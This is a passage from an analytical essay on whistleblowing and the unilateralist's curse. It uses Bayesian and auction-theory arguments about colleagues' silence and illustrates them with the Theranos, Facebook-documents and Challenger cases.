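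People further from the machines saw more reassuring evidence. At Holmes's trial, her lawyer showed Rosendorff an internal presentation in which only 11 of more than 600 tests in early 2014 had problems. Rosendorff replied that "something was not squaring up" with the failures he remembered, the Mountain View Voice reported. Important visitors could watch an Edison that appeared to be testing their blood but was running a program that did nothing, and staff tested some of their samples on other machines. Several trial witnesses said they did not understand the technology's limits until the *Wall Street Journal* reported them in October 2015.

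So a small group, including Cheung, had the evidence. Most of that group agreed with her, as far as the trial record shows, though witnesses at a fraud trial are not a random sample of staff. Most of the colleagues whose silence Theranos could have cited against her had never run a control or had seen only the tidier figures.

### What the inspectors found

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which regulates US blood-testing laboratories, inspected Theranos in late 2015, after Cheung had gone to the authorities. In *Proposed Sanctions* (2016), a letter to the company, CMS described the visit as a "recertification and complaint survey". The agency found five serious breaches of federal requirements, concerning the testing of blood cells, the laboratory's analytic systems, its director, its technical supervisor and its testing staff.

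In a finding closely related to Cheung's complaint, CMS cited the laboratory for having no quality-control procedure for the Edison before 15 May 2014, by which time she had left. Theranos replied that it had run controls before then, and its data showed that it had. But it could not tell the agency what procedure had determined how many controls to run or which results were acceptable. Inspectors also found that 29% of the Edison's quality-control checks in October 2014 fell outside the company's own limits, according to BioSpace's *Federal Health Regulators Release Lightly Redacted Theranos Report with More Details*. That is close to Cheung's one in four, though from a later period.

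The most alarming finding, of "immediate jeopardy" to patients, is weaker support for Cheung than it sounds, because her complaint was about the Edison. Theranos pointed out that the finding concerned only hematology, the testing of blood cells, and the letter from CMS confirms this.

Better support came from the company's own review. Kingshuk Das, a new laboratory director whom Holmes hired to respond to the regulator, concluded that every test run on the Edison might have affected patients and that the machine was unsuitable for clinical use. He found that Theranos had reported patients' results in 2014 and 2015 after quality-control checks had failed. In March 2016 Theranos voided all 50,000 to 60,000 results the Edison had produced in those two years. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Holmes conceded at trial that the inspectors' report vindicated Cheung's and Shultz's concerns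 about quality control.

Master (2021), in *Supplement to Expert Report of Stephen Master, MD, PhD, FCAP, FAACC*, reached the same verdict on the Edison from documents alone. The prosecution had retained him, but he gave each test a score based on the company's own figures:

sigma = (allowable error − bias) / imprecision.

Allowable error is the largest error a laboratory will accept, bias is the average error, and imprecision is the standard deviation of the errors, all as percentages. Specialists regard a score below 2 as unacceptable. The Edison's test for a pregnancy hormone scored 1.00 at low concentrations, and its vitamin D test scored 1.47. If errors are normally distributed, a score of 1.00 means that at least 16% of results have errors larger than the laboratory allows. Master called the Edison's quality-control records the worst he had examined in his career.

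### The odds when evidence is unequal

The odds rule multiplies a person's own odds by the likelihood ratio of each colleague's silence. In the earlier examples everyone's evidence was 75% accurate, but the rule also works with other accuracies. If a colleague's evidence is right with probability q, and she would disclose if it were favourable, her silence has a likelihood ratio of (1 − q)/q.

Suppose a potential whistleblower has favourable evidence that is 90% accurate, which gives her odds of 9 to 1, and her four colleagues say nothing. If their evidence is 75% accurate, each silence divides her odds by 3, so four silences reduce them to 1 to 9. Her confidence falls from 90% to 10%, even though her evidence is better than anyone else's in the group. If their evidence is only 55% accurate, each silence multiplies her odds by 0.82, and she ends up 80% confident. If they know nothing, their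 silence doesn't change her odds, and she stays at 90%.

Usually she will not know whether they have seen anything. Let r be the chance that a colleague has. A colleague is then silent if she has seen nothing or if what she saw was unfavourable, and the likelihood ratio of her silence becomes

(1 − rq) / (1 − r(1 − q)).

| What each of the four silent colleagues knows | Likelihood ratio of one silence | Whistleblower's confidence |
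|---|---|---|
| Has evidence that is 75% accurate | 0.33 | 10% |
| Has a 50% chance of having seen such evidence | 0.71 | 70% |
| Has evidence that is 55% accurate | 0.82 | 80% |
| Has a 10% chance of having seen evidence that is 75% accurate | 0.95 | 88% |
| Knows nothing | 1 | 90% |

In the table, two independent colleagues with 75% accurate evidence are enough to cancel the whistleblower's evidence, and so are eleven whose evidence is barely better than a coin toss. Knowing more than any one of her colleagues therefore does not justify ignoring them all. She is protected if her colleagues have little or no evidence, or if they would have kept quiet whatever they had seen.

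Colleagues with nothing to disclose also don't count toward N. A Theranos receptionist who told a reporter that the machines were no good could not have said how often they failed quality-control checks. If three of five people have nothing to disclose, the chance of a harmful disclosure in the original model (V\* = −1) falls from 58% to 29%.

The 90% is only an illustration, but we can roughly estimate how strong Cheung's kind of evidence was. Laboratories often set control limits at two standard deviations, which a sound test exceeds about 5% of the time. If a faulty test exceeds them 25% of the time, each failed check is five times as probable when the test is faulty, and each pass is 0.79 times as probable. Twenty checks with five failures would then multiply the odds of a fault by 5⁵ × 0.79¹⁵, or about 90. Someone who began undecided and saw these results would still think a fault slightly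 more likely than not after learning that four colleagues with 75% accurate evidence disagreed with her. With forty checks and ten failures, she would still be 99% confident of a fault after learning of the same disagreement.

This is how a recent graduate can know something that better-qualified people do not. Cheung had no special insight into blood chemistry, but she ran the controls day after day. The calculation assumes that the checks fail independently, and a single bad batch of control material could produce ten failures as easily as one. But the failures affected different tests and persisted when staff changed machines, which Cheung could cite as evidence against that explanation.

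### Oil leases and abstaining voters

Economists have studied the same contrast in auctions. In the wallet auction, people bid for the combined contents of their wallets, and all have equal evidence. *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* gives an example in which Alice has $30 and knows only that Bob has between $0 and $100. She adds his average of $50 to her own $30 and bids $80. If Bob reasons the same way, she wins only when he has less than she does, and she loses $20 on average when she wins. But if Alice had looked in Bob's wallet first, she would learn nothing new about its contents by winning, and she would have no reason to overpay.

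Engelbrecht-Wiggans, Milgrom and Weber analysed auctions of this second kind in 1983, in which one bidder has inside information about the prize and the others have only public information. Suppose an oil tract is equally likely to be worth any amount from nothing to $100 million, and the highest sealed bid wins. In equilibrium, an insider who knows the exact value bids half of it. The outsiders randomise their bids so that the highest is equally likely to fall anywhere from nothing to $50 million. An outsider who bids $40 million beats the insider only if the tract is worth less than $80 million. Such a tract is worth $40 million on average, so she breaks even on average. The insider makes about $17 million on average.

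Only outsiders therefore have to allow for the winner's curse. The insider bids below the value to make a profit, not because winning suggests he has made a mistake.

Hendricks and Porter tested the theory in 1988 with federal leases off Louisiana and Texas. Some tracts lay next to ones where companies had already found oil, and these neighbours knew far more about the geology than their rivals. The neighbours made an average net profit of nearly $7 million on each tract they won. Other companies lost an average of about $0.4 million per tract, statistically indistinguishable from breaking even. But when they won tracts on which no neighbour had bid, they lost about $2.7 million on average.

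That last figure is the most useful one for a whistleblower. A neighbour's failure to bid was bad news because neighbours knew what was under the seabed and would have bid if they had liked it. Likewise, a whistleblower should worry when people who have seen the same records, and would speak up if the records troubled them, stay silent. At Theranos, those people were the laboratory directors and senior scientists, and inside the company they told Holmes much the same as Cheung and Shultz did.

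In 1996, Feddersen and Pesendorfer found a related result for elections, which they called the swing voter's curse. Suppose two colleagues vote on whether to disclose something, with a coin toss to break a tie. One knows the right answer, and the other has a hunch that is right 60% of the time. The second colleague's vote changes the outcome only if she disagrees with the first, and then it turns a correct decision into a coin toss. She therefore does better to abstain, even though her hunch is probably right. Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey reported in 2010 that laboratory voters behaved much as this theory predicts.

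The same reasoning applies when any one person can disclose. Suppose one employee has 90% accurate evidence and four others have 55% accurate evidence. If disclosure would be harmful and everyone acts on her own evidence, somebody will disclose 92% of the time. If the four with weak evidence leave the decision to the fifth, that drops to 10%. A good disclosure then fails to happen 10% of the time instead of 0.4%, but if disclosure is equally likely to be good or harmful, the group's overall error rate falls from 46% to 10%.

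The advice to hold back should therefore apply mainly to people who know little. If an employee's evidence is 55% accurate and she finds that her well-informed colleague has said nothing, she should be only 12% confident that disclosure would do good. The well-informed colleague can learn much less from her silence. An employer who says "nobody else has complained" may be treating people who had no opinion as if they had decided against complaining.

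### When a colleague is a peer

A philosophical argument for deference raises the same question about evidence. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they are equally familiar with the relevant evidence and arguments and equally good at assessing them. Many hold that you should become much less confident when you learn that a peer disagrees with you. In David Christensen's well-known example, friends calculate their equal shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while another gets $45. If both are usually reliable, neither has good reason to assume that the other made the mistake.

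The example depends on both friends having seen the bill. If one of them had left the table before the others ordered dessert, her $43 would be no reason to doubt the $45. She may be just as good at arithmetic, but she is working from the wrong numbers. A colleague who has never seen a whistleblower's evidence is in the same position, and she doesn't disagree with the whistleblower until she has an opinion about that evidence.

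If a colleague has useful evidence that differs from the whistleblower's, averaging their opinions would still be a mistake. Suppose each has an independent piece of evidence that is 75% accurate and points to fraud. If they average their opinions, they stay at 75%. If they combine the evidence, the odds of fraud are 3 × 3 to 1, or 9 to 1, so they should be 90% confident.

Holmes's lawyers tried to show that Cheung was less qualified than her superiors by pointing out that a medical doctor and managers with PhDs had overseen her work, according to MassDevice's *Theranos whistleblower testifies to blood analyzer inaccuracies in Elizabeth Holmes fraud trial*. Their qualifications are relevant because peers must be equally familiar with the evidence and equally good at assessing it. But how much expertise matters depends on the question. The Ninth Circuit repeated the trial judge's example that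 a person doesn't need an engineering degree to suspect a toaster's design if several toasters of the same model keep burning bread on ordinary settings. Pandori, by contrast, had compared results from Theranos machines with results from established ones, and he testified that only an expert would see that the differences were large. Cheung had good reason to trust her judgment about whether the controls were failing, but less reason to trust her judgment about what a given error would mean for a patient.

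### Facts and consequences

As with LaMDA, whether to disclose depends on more than whether the claim is true. Suppose someone is 99% sure that a company's blood tests are unreliable, but only 60% sure that going to a newspaper would do good if they are. Assuming it would do no good if the tests are sound, her confidence that V\* is positive is 0.99 × 0.6, or about 59%. Being certain that the tests are unreliable would raise it only to 60%.

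She may have no advantage on this second question. Others may know whether a repair is under way, whether patients would stop taking needed tests, or what a regulator would do with a complaint. If two colleagues know all about the failures, have 75% accurate evidence about the consequences, and have decided against going outside the company, her confidence should fall from 60% to 14%. The curse then applies to her almost as it applied to Lemoine, although she is right about the facts.

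Colleagues' silence is evidence against disclosure only if they know there is something to disclose. Someone who has never heard of the failed controls cannot have weighed what would happen if the public learned of them. The whistleblower could still ask him a general question, such as whether a laboratory worker should tell the regulator if a quarter of controls fail, and he might answer it well.

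At Theranos the consequences were easier to judge than in many cases. The company was sending patients results, some of which were badly wrong. Theranos told one woman that she was about to miscarry when her pregnancy was healthy, and another patient's results wrongly indicated late-stage prostate cancer. A complaint to CMS would lead, at worst, to an unnecessary inspection. It is harder to see how V\* could have been negative for that complaint than for a front-page story, since the agency could check the claim before anybody acted on it.

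Cheung's evidence also supported a narrower accusation than the one that made Theranos notorious. As a laboratory associate in 2014, she could say with great confidence that the tests kept failing their controls. She had no comparable evidence about the company's accounts, Holmes's false claims that the military used the device in battle, or the drug companies' logos that Holmes had added to reports without permission. Calling the company a fraud would therefore have been partly a guess, even though it turned out to be true. The jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors and acquitted her of the charges concerning patients, although another jury convicted Balwani of both.

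### Innocent explanations and scattered fragments

A person with private evidence may not know of an innocent explanation for it. To explain what Cheung had seen, Holmes's lawyers suggested that she knew only a small part of the company's operations and that management was already trying to fix the errors with better procedures, Courthouse News reported. They also had her acknowledge that the controls used special materials rather than patients' blood.

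Another plausible explanation for the high failure rate was that the controls were working, since the procedure was not to use an Edison for patients while it was failing them. But staff deleted inconvenient data points, and a check that staff can edit until it passes doesn't protect patients. Das later found that patients had received results after failed controls, which was more direct evidence against this explanation.

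Holmes blamed poor laboratory practice rather than the device. Das did not find this convincing, but even if it had been true, it would hardly have weakened the case for disclosure, because a false result is just as bad for a patient when the technicians are at fault. To defeat that case, an innocent explanation has to show that disclosure would do no good, not just that the whistleblower is wrong about the cause.

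Private evidence also has a problem that a single whistleblower cannot see from her own position. Suppose a company is honest, but each of its 20 teams has a 5% chance of finding harmless records that look like fraud. The chance that no team finds any is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one team will. That team's members may read the records carefully and reason well, but they are still the unlucky team, just as the naive discloser in the original model is the person with the unlucky error.

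Here the mistake comes from which records people happen to see, not from how they judge them. Having evidence that nobody else has therefore doesn't protect against the mistake, because the team that found the misleading records would also be expected to have such evidence.

Suppose that 5% of companies like theirs commit fraud, and that each team has a 50% chance of seeing such records if there is fraud and a 5% chance if there isn't. Seeing the records then raises the team's confidence that there is fraud from 5% to 34%. If the fraud would have left traces all over the company, and other teams would have spoken up about them, their silence should lower that figure a great deal. If it would have left traces in only one office, their silence should barely change the figure.

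One remedy is to demand stronger evidence. To keep the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the company at 5%, each of the 20 teams could have at most a 0.26% chance of raising one. Two independent signs of fraud, each with a 5% chance of appearing by accident, would both appear in a given team only 0.25% of the time. Requiring both signs would therefore keep the chance of a false alarm across all 20 teams at about 5%. In Cheung's case, the odd readings of her own blood were separate from the failed controls, and the controls failed for several substances.

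### Would an impartial observer agree?

The business ethicist Richard De George proposed a well-known set of conditions for whistleblowing that includes a test of evidence. In his account, an employee may go public if the company threatens serious harm, she has told her immediate superior, and she has exhausted the channels inside the company. She has a duty to go public only if she also has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right about the danger, and good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change.

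The evidence condition deals well with errors of judgment. The whistleblower asks what somebody with no stake in the answer would conclude from the same documents, rather than how sure she is herself. If she has been carried away, as Lemoine perhaps was, such a person would probably notice. Shultz and Cheung would probably have met the condition, because Master did not need to see an Edison to reach his conclusions, and at least some of the relevant records already existed when the two complained. The separate condition about bringing change is also sensible, because documents can prove that a test fails without showing that publicity would help.

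De George applies the evidence condition to the duty to disclose, so an employee without documents may still go public once internal channels have failed. Given the unilateralist's curse, this seems too lenient when many people have similar evidence, because the most alarmed of them will go public. In other cases the condition may be too strict. If there is a 30% chance that patients are receiving dangerous results, an impartial observer would not be convinced, but a confidential report to an inspector could easily be worth making.

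The impartial observer test helps much less when someone has only fragments of the evidence. An impartial observer who sees only the misleading records of one unlucky team will be misled too. He would need the other 19 teams' records, which a regulator can often request but an imagined observer cannot. In the Theranos files, CMS found failed controls from October 2014, six months after Cheung had left the company.

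## The Facebook documents, 2021: many could disclose and few would

At Theranos only a small group had seen the tests fail. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, gave the press and the authorities thousands of pages that a large part of the company's staff could have opened, and almost none of those people had disclosed anything. The number of people with access does not by itself show that the unilateralist's curse was severe, or that their silence is strong evidence against her decision. Both depend on how many of them had read the files, how many could have done what she did, and what they would have lost by doing it.

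### What Haugen copied and who could open it

Facebook hired Haugen in 2019 and assigned her to Civic Integrity, a team that worked on risks to elections, including misinformation. After the 2020 US election, Facebook dissolved the team and gave its work to other units. In CBS News' *Whistleblower*, she said this was when she stopped trusting the company to invest enough in safety. That December, according to Deccan Herald, she met Jeff Horwitz, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, on a hiking trail in Oakland. She left Facebook the following May.

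Facebook's staff shared and debated research on Workplace, an internal network almost identical to the public site. Haugen browsed it from home and photographed her screen with her phone, which was less likely to arouse suspicion than downloading files, according to Business Report's *This is how Facebook whistle-blower Frances Haugen took documents from Facebook* (2021). Reports differ on how much she took. CBS News reported tens of thousands of pages, CNN (2021) reported that more than ten thousand pages were submitted to regulators and Congress, and Gizmodo counted over 1,300 documents.

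The *Journal* had the documents first and began publishing on 13 September 2021. That month her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors. Congress received redacted copies. On 7 October, two days after testifying to a Senate committee, she offered redacted copies to reporters from 17 more American outlets. A European group worked on the documents at the same time. She therefore made several disclosures, and V\* may differ between them.

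Frances Haugen's lawyers said that most, and perhaps all, of the files were available to "a large swath" of Facebook's employees, who then numbered roughly 60,000, and that she would probably have had access even on another team. The lawyers had a motive to say this, since it makes her look less like an intruder, but Facebook's response suggests they were right. Fox Business' *Facebook restricts employee access to some internal discussion groups* reported that after the leak the company limited who could view discussions of platform safety and election integrity.

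It is much less clear how many of them had read the files. Newton (2018) reports in *Here are the internal Facebook posts of employees discussing today's leaked memo* that nearly 3,000 employees had reacted to a 2016 memo by Andrew Bosworth, a vice president, about the consequences of pursuing growth at all costs. That number is a rough guide to readership, since people also read posts without reacting to them. The memo had just leaked, so an ordinary research post probably had far fewer readers.

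Haugen may have been the only person who had read the whole collection. In her last weeks at the company, she searched well beyond her own job. She had never worked on Instagram, for example, but one of the files was a slideshow that Instagram's leaders had presented to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. During those weeks, Horwitz asked questions that helped her decide what mattered. She told him in *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect* (Hendrix, 2022) that this had given her a fuller picture than she could have formed alone.

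### The objection that she chose the documents

According to Fortune (2021), Facebook objected that "a curated selection out of millions of documents" could not support fair conclusions about the company. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), Facebook's vice president of global affairs, accused the newspaper of cherry-picking quotations from individual pieces of leaked material. Vanian (2021) reported in *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg strikes back at media coverage and Apple* that Zuckerberg told financial analysts the press was using the documents selectively to paint "a false picture".

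The objection has some force. Even if Facebook had only two million documents, 1,300 would be less than one in a thousand, and a patient critic could probably find that many to support almost any opinion of a company that size. Many of the files were also posts and comment threads, in which an angry comment from an engineer shows only that one engineer was angry. Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* says that anyone at Facebook could post about anything, sometimes with little thought or context.

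The objection is weaker against documents that summarize the company's own data. In one of them, Facebook researchers estimated that the company might act on as little as 3 to 5% of hate speech, although they added that nobody in the world did better. Millions of other documents don't undermine that estimate unless one contains a correction, which Facebook was free to publish. Motherboard suggested that Facebook hand over the documents. KION pointed out that Facebook had been selective about which of its research it made public.

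Clegg did supply context that the *Journal*'s article about vaccine misinformation had not given enough weight. He wrote that vaccine hesitancy among Facebook's American users had fallen by about 50% since January. But hesitancy could have fallen for reasons unrelated to Facebook, so the figure does not show that the article was wrong about the misinformation.

Haugen told CBS News that she wanted to take enough material that nobody could question whether it was real. She also gave the *Journal* permission to publish the documents in full, but it declined. When she invited other outlets in, they could check the *Journal*'s omissions but not her own.

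A misleading selection of documents would lower V\*, because the public might draw the wrong conclusion from it. It could also mislead the whistleblower herself, as could the lack of context that Holmes's lawyers attributed to Cheung. But it would not affect how many people could have made the disclosure.

### Access, knowledge, ability and willingness

Someone who says that 60,000 people could have leaked the Facebook files is probably counting everyone who had access. That number matters to a security department but, as at Theranos, only the silence of people who had looked at the files can be evidence about V\*.

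Not everyone who had read the posts could have disclosed them. Haugen had to recognise which posts were important, copy them without being detected, and find a reporter and lawyers. She understood what she was reading because she had worked on ranking algorithms for years, but she told Horwitz that she had no idea how to choose between law firms. Someone who had read one alarming post and remembered the gist could not have made the same disclosure.

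A person with access can become able to disclose if she wants to enough. Haugen did this when she went looking for files outside her job. Bostrom and colleagues mention a related difficulty in deciding who should vote on an action, which is that some people cannot take it only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and never acquired the means. Facebook employees who thought leaking was wrong would not have photographed documents on Workplace. A whistleblower who compares herself only with colleagues who already have copies may therefore be leaving out most of the people who disagree with her.

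A person who is able to disclose is willing if she would do so when her estimate of V\* was positive, despite the personal risk. The original formula assumes that everyone who is able is also willing.

After the leak, Facebook introduced an "Integrity Umbrella", a list of staff in its Integrity division who could automatically join private discussion groups. According to *Meta facebook leak lockdown* (2021), several employees pointed out that this would not have stopped Haugen, who worked in Integrity when she gathered the files. The new system reduced the number of people with access, but those most likely to understand the material still had it.

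The formula gives a reason to doubt that N was anywhere near 60,000. Suppose a disclosure would be so harmful that V\* = −4, four times the size of a typical error. One person would mistakenly disclose only about three times in 100,000. But if 60,000 people were able and willing, and their errors were independent, the chance that somebody would disclose would still be 85%. A company like that could hardly keep anything secret, however disastrous its release. Facebook did leak, but not on that scale, so either very few employees could and would have made such disclosures or their errors were far from independent, and probably both.

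### When few of those able are willing

Let w be the chance that an able person is willing, whatever she believes about the disclosure. She makes a harmful disclosure only if she is willing and also overestimates its value enough, so the chance that at least one of N people does so becomes

P = 1 − (1 − wp)^N,

where p is the chance that one person's estimate is wrongly positive, as before. With V\* = −1, p is about 16%. The table shows the results for 100 able people.

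| Chance that each of 100 able people is willing | Harmful disclosure happens (V\* = −1) | Good disclosure never happens (V\* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | over 99.99% | under 0.001% |
| 10% | 80% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 15% | 43% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 92% |

If all 100 people are willing to disclose, a harmful disclosure is almost certain. If each person is willing 1% of the time, the chance of a harmful disclosure falls to about 15%, but a good disclosure fails to happen 43% of the time. Most of those failures happen because none of the 100 is willing, which has a 37% chance, rather than because of anyone's judgment.

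On average, one person in that group of 100 is willing to speak, yet the group does worse than a single willing person, who would miss 16% of good disclosures and make 16% of harmful ones. The group sometimes has nobody willing to speak and sometimes has two or three people, so it misses more good disclosures without avoiding many more harmful ones.

The calculation also assumes that each person's willingness is independent of the others'. But a single event, such as a new law, can change everyone's mind about the risk. In the extreme case, either all 100 people are willing or none is. If the chance that all are willing is 1%, a harmful disclosure happens about 1% of the time and a good one fails to happen 99% of the time. At Facebook, Haugen's decision to come forward may have changed many minds at once. Horwitz told her that the company's culture of non-disclosure agreements no longer kept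 people silent, and that many former employees became willing to talk once reporters had the documents. Her lawyers heard from other potential whistleblowers, and one filed an anonymous complaint with the SEC that October.

### What silence means when people are afraid

Fear also changes how much a whistleblower should infer from her colleagues' silence. In the five-person example from the LaMDA case, each person had evidence that was 75% accurate and acted on it alone. A person with favourable evidence who learned that the other four were silent should have been only 3.6% confident that disclosure would do good.

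Suppose that each colleague would stay silent 90% of the time whatever she thought, and would act on her evidence the other 10% of the time. If disclosure would be good, a colleague stays silent with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 92.5%. If it would be bad, she stays silent with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.75, or 97.5%. The likelihood ratio of her silence is 0.925/0.975, about 0.95, compared with one third when nobody was afraid. Four silences reduce the whistleblower's odds that disclosure would be good from 3 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1, so she should still be 71% confident that it would be.

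The arithmetic is the same as for a colleague who has only a 10% chance of having seen the evidence.

Weak evidence from many colleagues can add up. If 99 informed colleagues are each willing to disclose 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, their combined silence should reduce her confidence from 75% to about 2%. If each is willing only 1% of the time, it should reduce it to 65%. A whistleblower in a large organisation therefore needs some idea of how frightened people are, because the impression that "nobody here would dare" could fit a willingness of either 10% or 1%.

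How willing people are to report a worry probably depends on where the report would go, since telling a manager is usually less risky than calling a reporter. A whistleblower can therefore learn more by asking whether colleagues have raised concerns internally than by asking whether anyone else has gone to the press. Suppose each informed colleague would be willing to tell a manager 60% of the time. If four of them have raised no concern even internally, her confidence should fall from 75% to 34%. If they would be willing to call a reporter only 1% of the time, their silence in the press should barely change her confidence.

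Facebook employees could speak up internally at fairly little risk, and many did. CBS News described employees raging on an internal message board after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Its reporters looked for positive comments and found one defending the leadership, to which another employee replied that the writer must be new. Sophie Zhang, a data scientist who had accused Facebook of ignoring fake accounts that interfered in foreign elections, recalled that when she joined, about 70% of employees believed the company was making the world better, and that by the time Facebook fired her in 2020, about 50% did. Haugen selected the message board excerpts and Zhang gave the percentages from memory, but this evidence makes it hard to interpret the staff's silence toward the press as satisfaction with the company.

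The same sources suggest that unhappy colleagues might have opposed her disclosure. One employee who described co-workers as angry and powerless nonetheless wrote that anyone who wanted to fix Facebook should "do it within". *Facebook Employees Are Reportedly Deleting Controversial Internal Messages* (Morris, 2018) reports that when Bosworth's memo leaked in 2018, many employees called for tougher action against leakers, and some urged the company to hunt them down. Those opinions are about the value of leaking, so they are closer to V\* than opinions about Facebook's products are. They gave Haugen more reason to lower her confidence than the silence of 60,000 people did. But most of them were about leaks in general and came from people who had not seen what she had collected.

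Haugen has defended her co-workers' silence. She told Horwitz that they felt torn, because people might die if nobody fixed the problems, but if they left, there would be one less good person working on them. She also said that executives told staff reporters were selfish and only wanted fame, and that the culture taught employees to put loyalty to colleagues first. None of these reasons for silence depends on whether a particular disclosure would do good.

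### Personal cost as a higher threshold

In the model so far, a frightened person stays silent whatever she believes. Most people would probably speak if the stakes seemed high enough. Suppose someone expects to lose c by disclosing, and gives the common good a weight of k relative to her own welfare. She discloses only if k times her estimate of V\* exceeds c, so her threshold is c/k instead of zero.

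At Facebook, c included hostility from colleagues and the risk of dismissal, since the company threatened to fire anyone it caught leaking. People around Haugen warned her that she could go to jail and mentioned Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning. Horwitz thought this absurd, since Haugen had no security clearance, but an employee who believes such a warning will behave as if it were true. Non-disclosure agreements also raise c, as the exit agreements at the AI company OpenAI later did. The size of c also depends on who receives the disclosure. One of Haugen's lawyers pointed out that companies cannot legally stop employees from sharing internal documents with the SEC, so the threshold for an SEC complaint should be lower than for a leak to a newspaper.

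The next table assumes that everyone able to disclose is willing to do so if her estimate is above 2.

| People able to disclose (N), threshold of 2 | Harmful disclosure happens (V\* = −1) | Good disclosure never happens (V\* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 84% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 18% |
| 100 | 13% | under 0.001% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | under 0.001% |

When four people are able to disclose, a good disclosure is missed half the time and a harmful one almost never happens. If 10,000 people can disclose, a harmful disclosure is nearly certain even though they fear the personal consequences, because somebody will make an error larger than 3. The true probability would be lower, since 10,000 people who read the same posts would not make independent errors. Fear of the personal consequences therefore does not solve the curse in general.

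The same assumptions that gave a best shared threshold of 1 for four people give 2 for about 30 people and 2.5 for 100. If fear has already set everyone's threshold at 2, a group of four discloses too little and a group of 100 slightly too much. The four should try to become braver, not hold back further because of the curse, since fear already holds them back more than the curse requires.

If most of the disclosures people consider would do good, or if people tend to make the same errors, the crossover comes above 30. For a whistleblower who faces serious retaliation and is one of only a handful of people able to disclose, a missed disclosure is the more likely mistake.

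Silence is also still some evidence against disclosure when people have this kind of fear. With a threshold of 2, a colleague stays silent 84% of the time if V\* = +1 and 99.9% of the time if V\* = −1, so four silences roughly halve the odds in favour of disclosure. Four silences from people with a threshold of zero would cut those odds by a factor of nearly 800.

### Who is left when most people are afraid

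A sceptic could reply that fear may silence the cautious but not those who want revenge or money, or who are never in doubt. A group with few willing people could then still make harmful disclosures often. Suppose that five of the 100 able people have a grudge, and that each would independently disclose half the time, whether disclosure would do good or harm. When disclosure would do harm, the chance that at least one of them discloses is almost 97%, even if fear keeps the other 95 silent.

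The reply is right about people like that, but high personal risk can also improve the quality of disclosures. For one unbiased person deciding alone, raising the threshold for disclosure from zero to 2 lowers the harmful share of her disclosures from 25% to 4%. The effect depends on whether people overcome their fear because their evidence is strong or for an unrelated reason.

The prospect of a reward could be such a reason. The SEC can give a whistleblower between 10 and 30% of what a company has to pay, and in September 2021 it announced an award of $110 million to an unnamed person. It pays only if its action against the company succeeds, so someone whose evidence gives a 60% chance of success can expect ten times as much as someone with a 6% chance and the same potential penalty. The reward therefore favours people with good evidence that the company broke securities law, which is not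 quite the same as evidence that disclosure would serve the common good.

Haugen could have received such an award, but she told a columnist that she was financially secure "because I did buy crypto at the right time". He looked into hints from Facebook and its allies about her motives and found nothing to support them. She lived with her parents for six months during the pandemic and had them to talk to while she was deciding. Savings and a supportive family make disclosure easier without giving anyone a reason to overestimate its value. Someone with those advantages may act on an estimate that many of her colleagues share but cannot risk acting on, so the person who discloses need not be the one with the highest estimate.

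Overconfidence is harder to rule out. Haugen told Horwitz she believed 10 to 20 million lives were at stake over the next 20 years, mainly in countries where Facebook was most people's internet. She also said she could accept ten years in prison because she would sleep at night. She offered no calculation for the figure, and she had lost a friend to online conspiracy theories, which could have made the danger seem greater to her than it was. Under the unilateralist's curse, the person who discloses is likely to have an extremely high estimate, so hers should be discounted accordingly. But a complaint to the SEC could have been worth making even if she had overestimated the number of lives a thousandfold.

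## The Challenger launch, 1986: an employer with a stake in the answer

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised against launching in the cold. Their managers presented this advice to NASA, then withdrew it when NASA objected. Unlike Haugen, who had to guess what her colleagues' silence meant, these engineers had an explicit answer from their employer, which stood to lose business by agreeing with them.

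### What the engineers knew about cold seals

Each booster was a stack of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings at each joint to keep the burning gas inside. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* sets out what Thiokol had learned about these rings. In January 1985 a shuttle launched with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest of any launch until then, and hot gas got past the first ring in two of the joints. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who inspected the parts, found the grease between the rings burnt as black as coal.

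Thiokol then tested how well a rubber O-ring could follow the metal as a joint opened. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. A real joint has to seal within a fraction of a second of ignition. The forecast for Challenger's launch was about 26°F, so the engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer.

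Their case had gaps. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F, though he thought the damage from the cold flight was much worse. NASA officials later said they had rejected the advice because the data "didn't hold together," according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

The flight records supported a better argument, which nobody made. The managers looked only at flights with damaged O-rings, which had launched at 53 to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The Rogers Commission added the flights without damage. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. All seven flights returned safely despite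 the damage, but Challenger was about to launch in far colder weather than any of them.

### How the advice changed

The evening's teleconference linked Thiokol's plant in Utah with the Kennedy Space Center in Florida and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, presented the recommendation. According to testimony to the Rogers Commission, George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by it but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch limit the night before a flight. He later said he might have asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, but that people had quoted the remark out of context.

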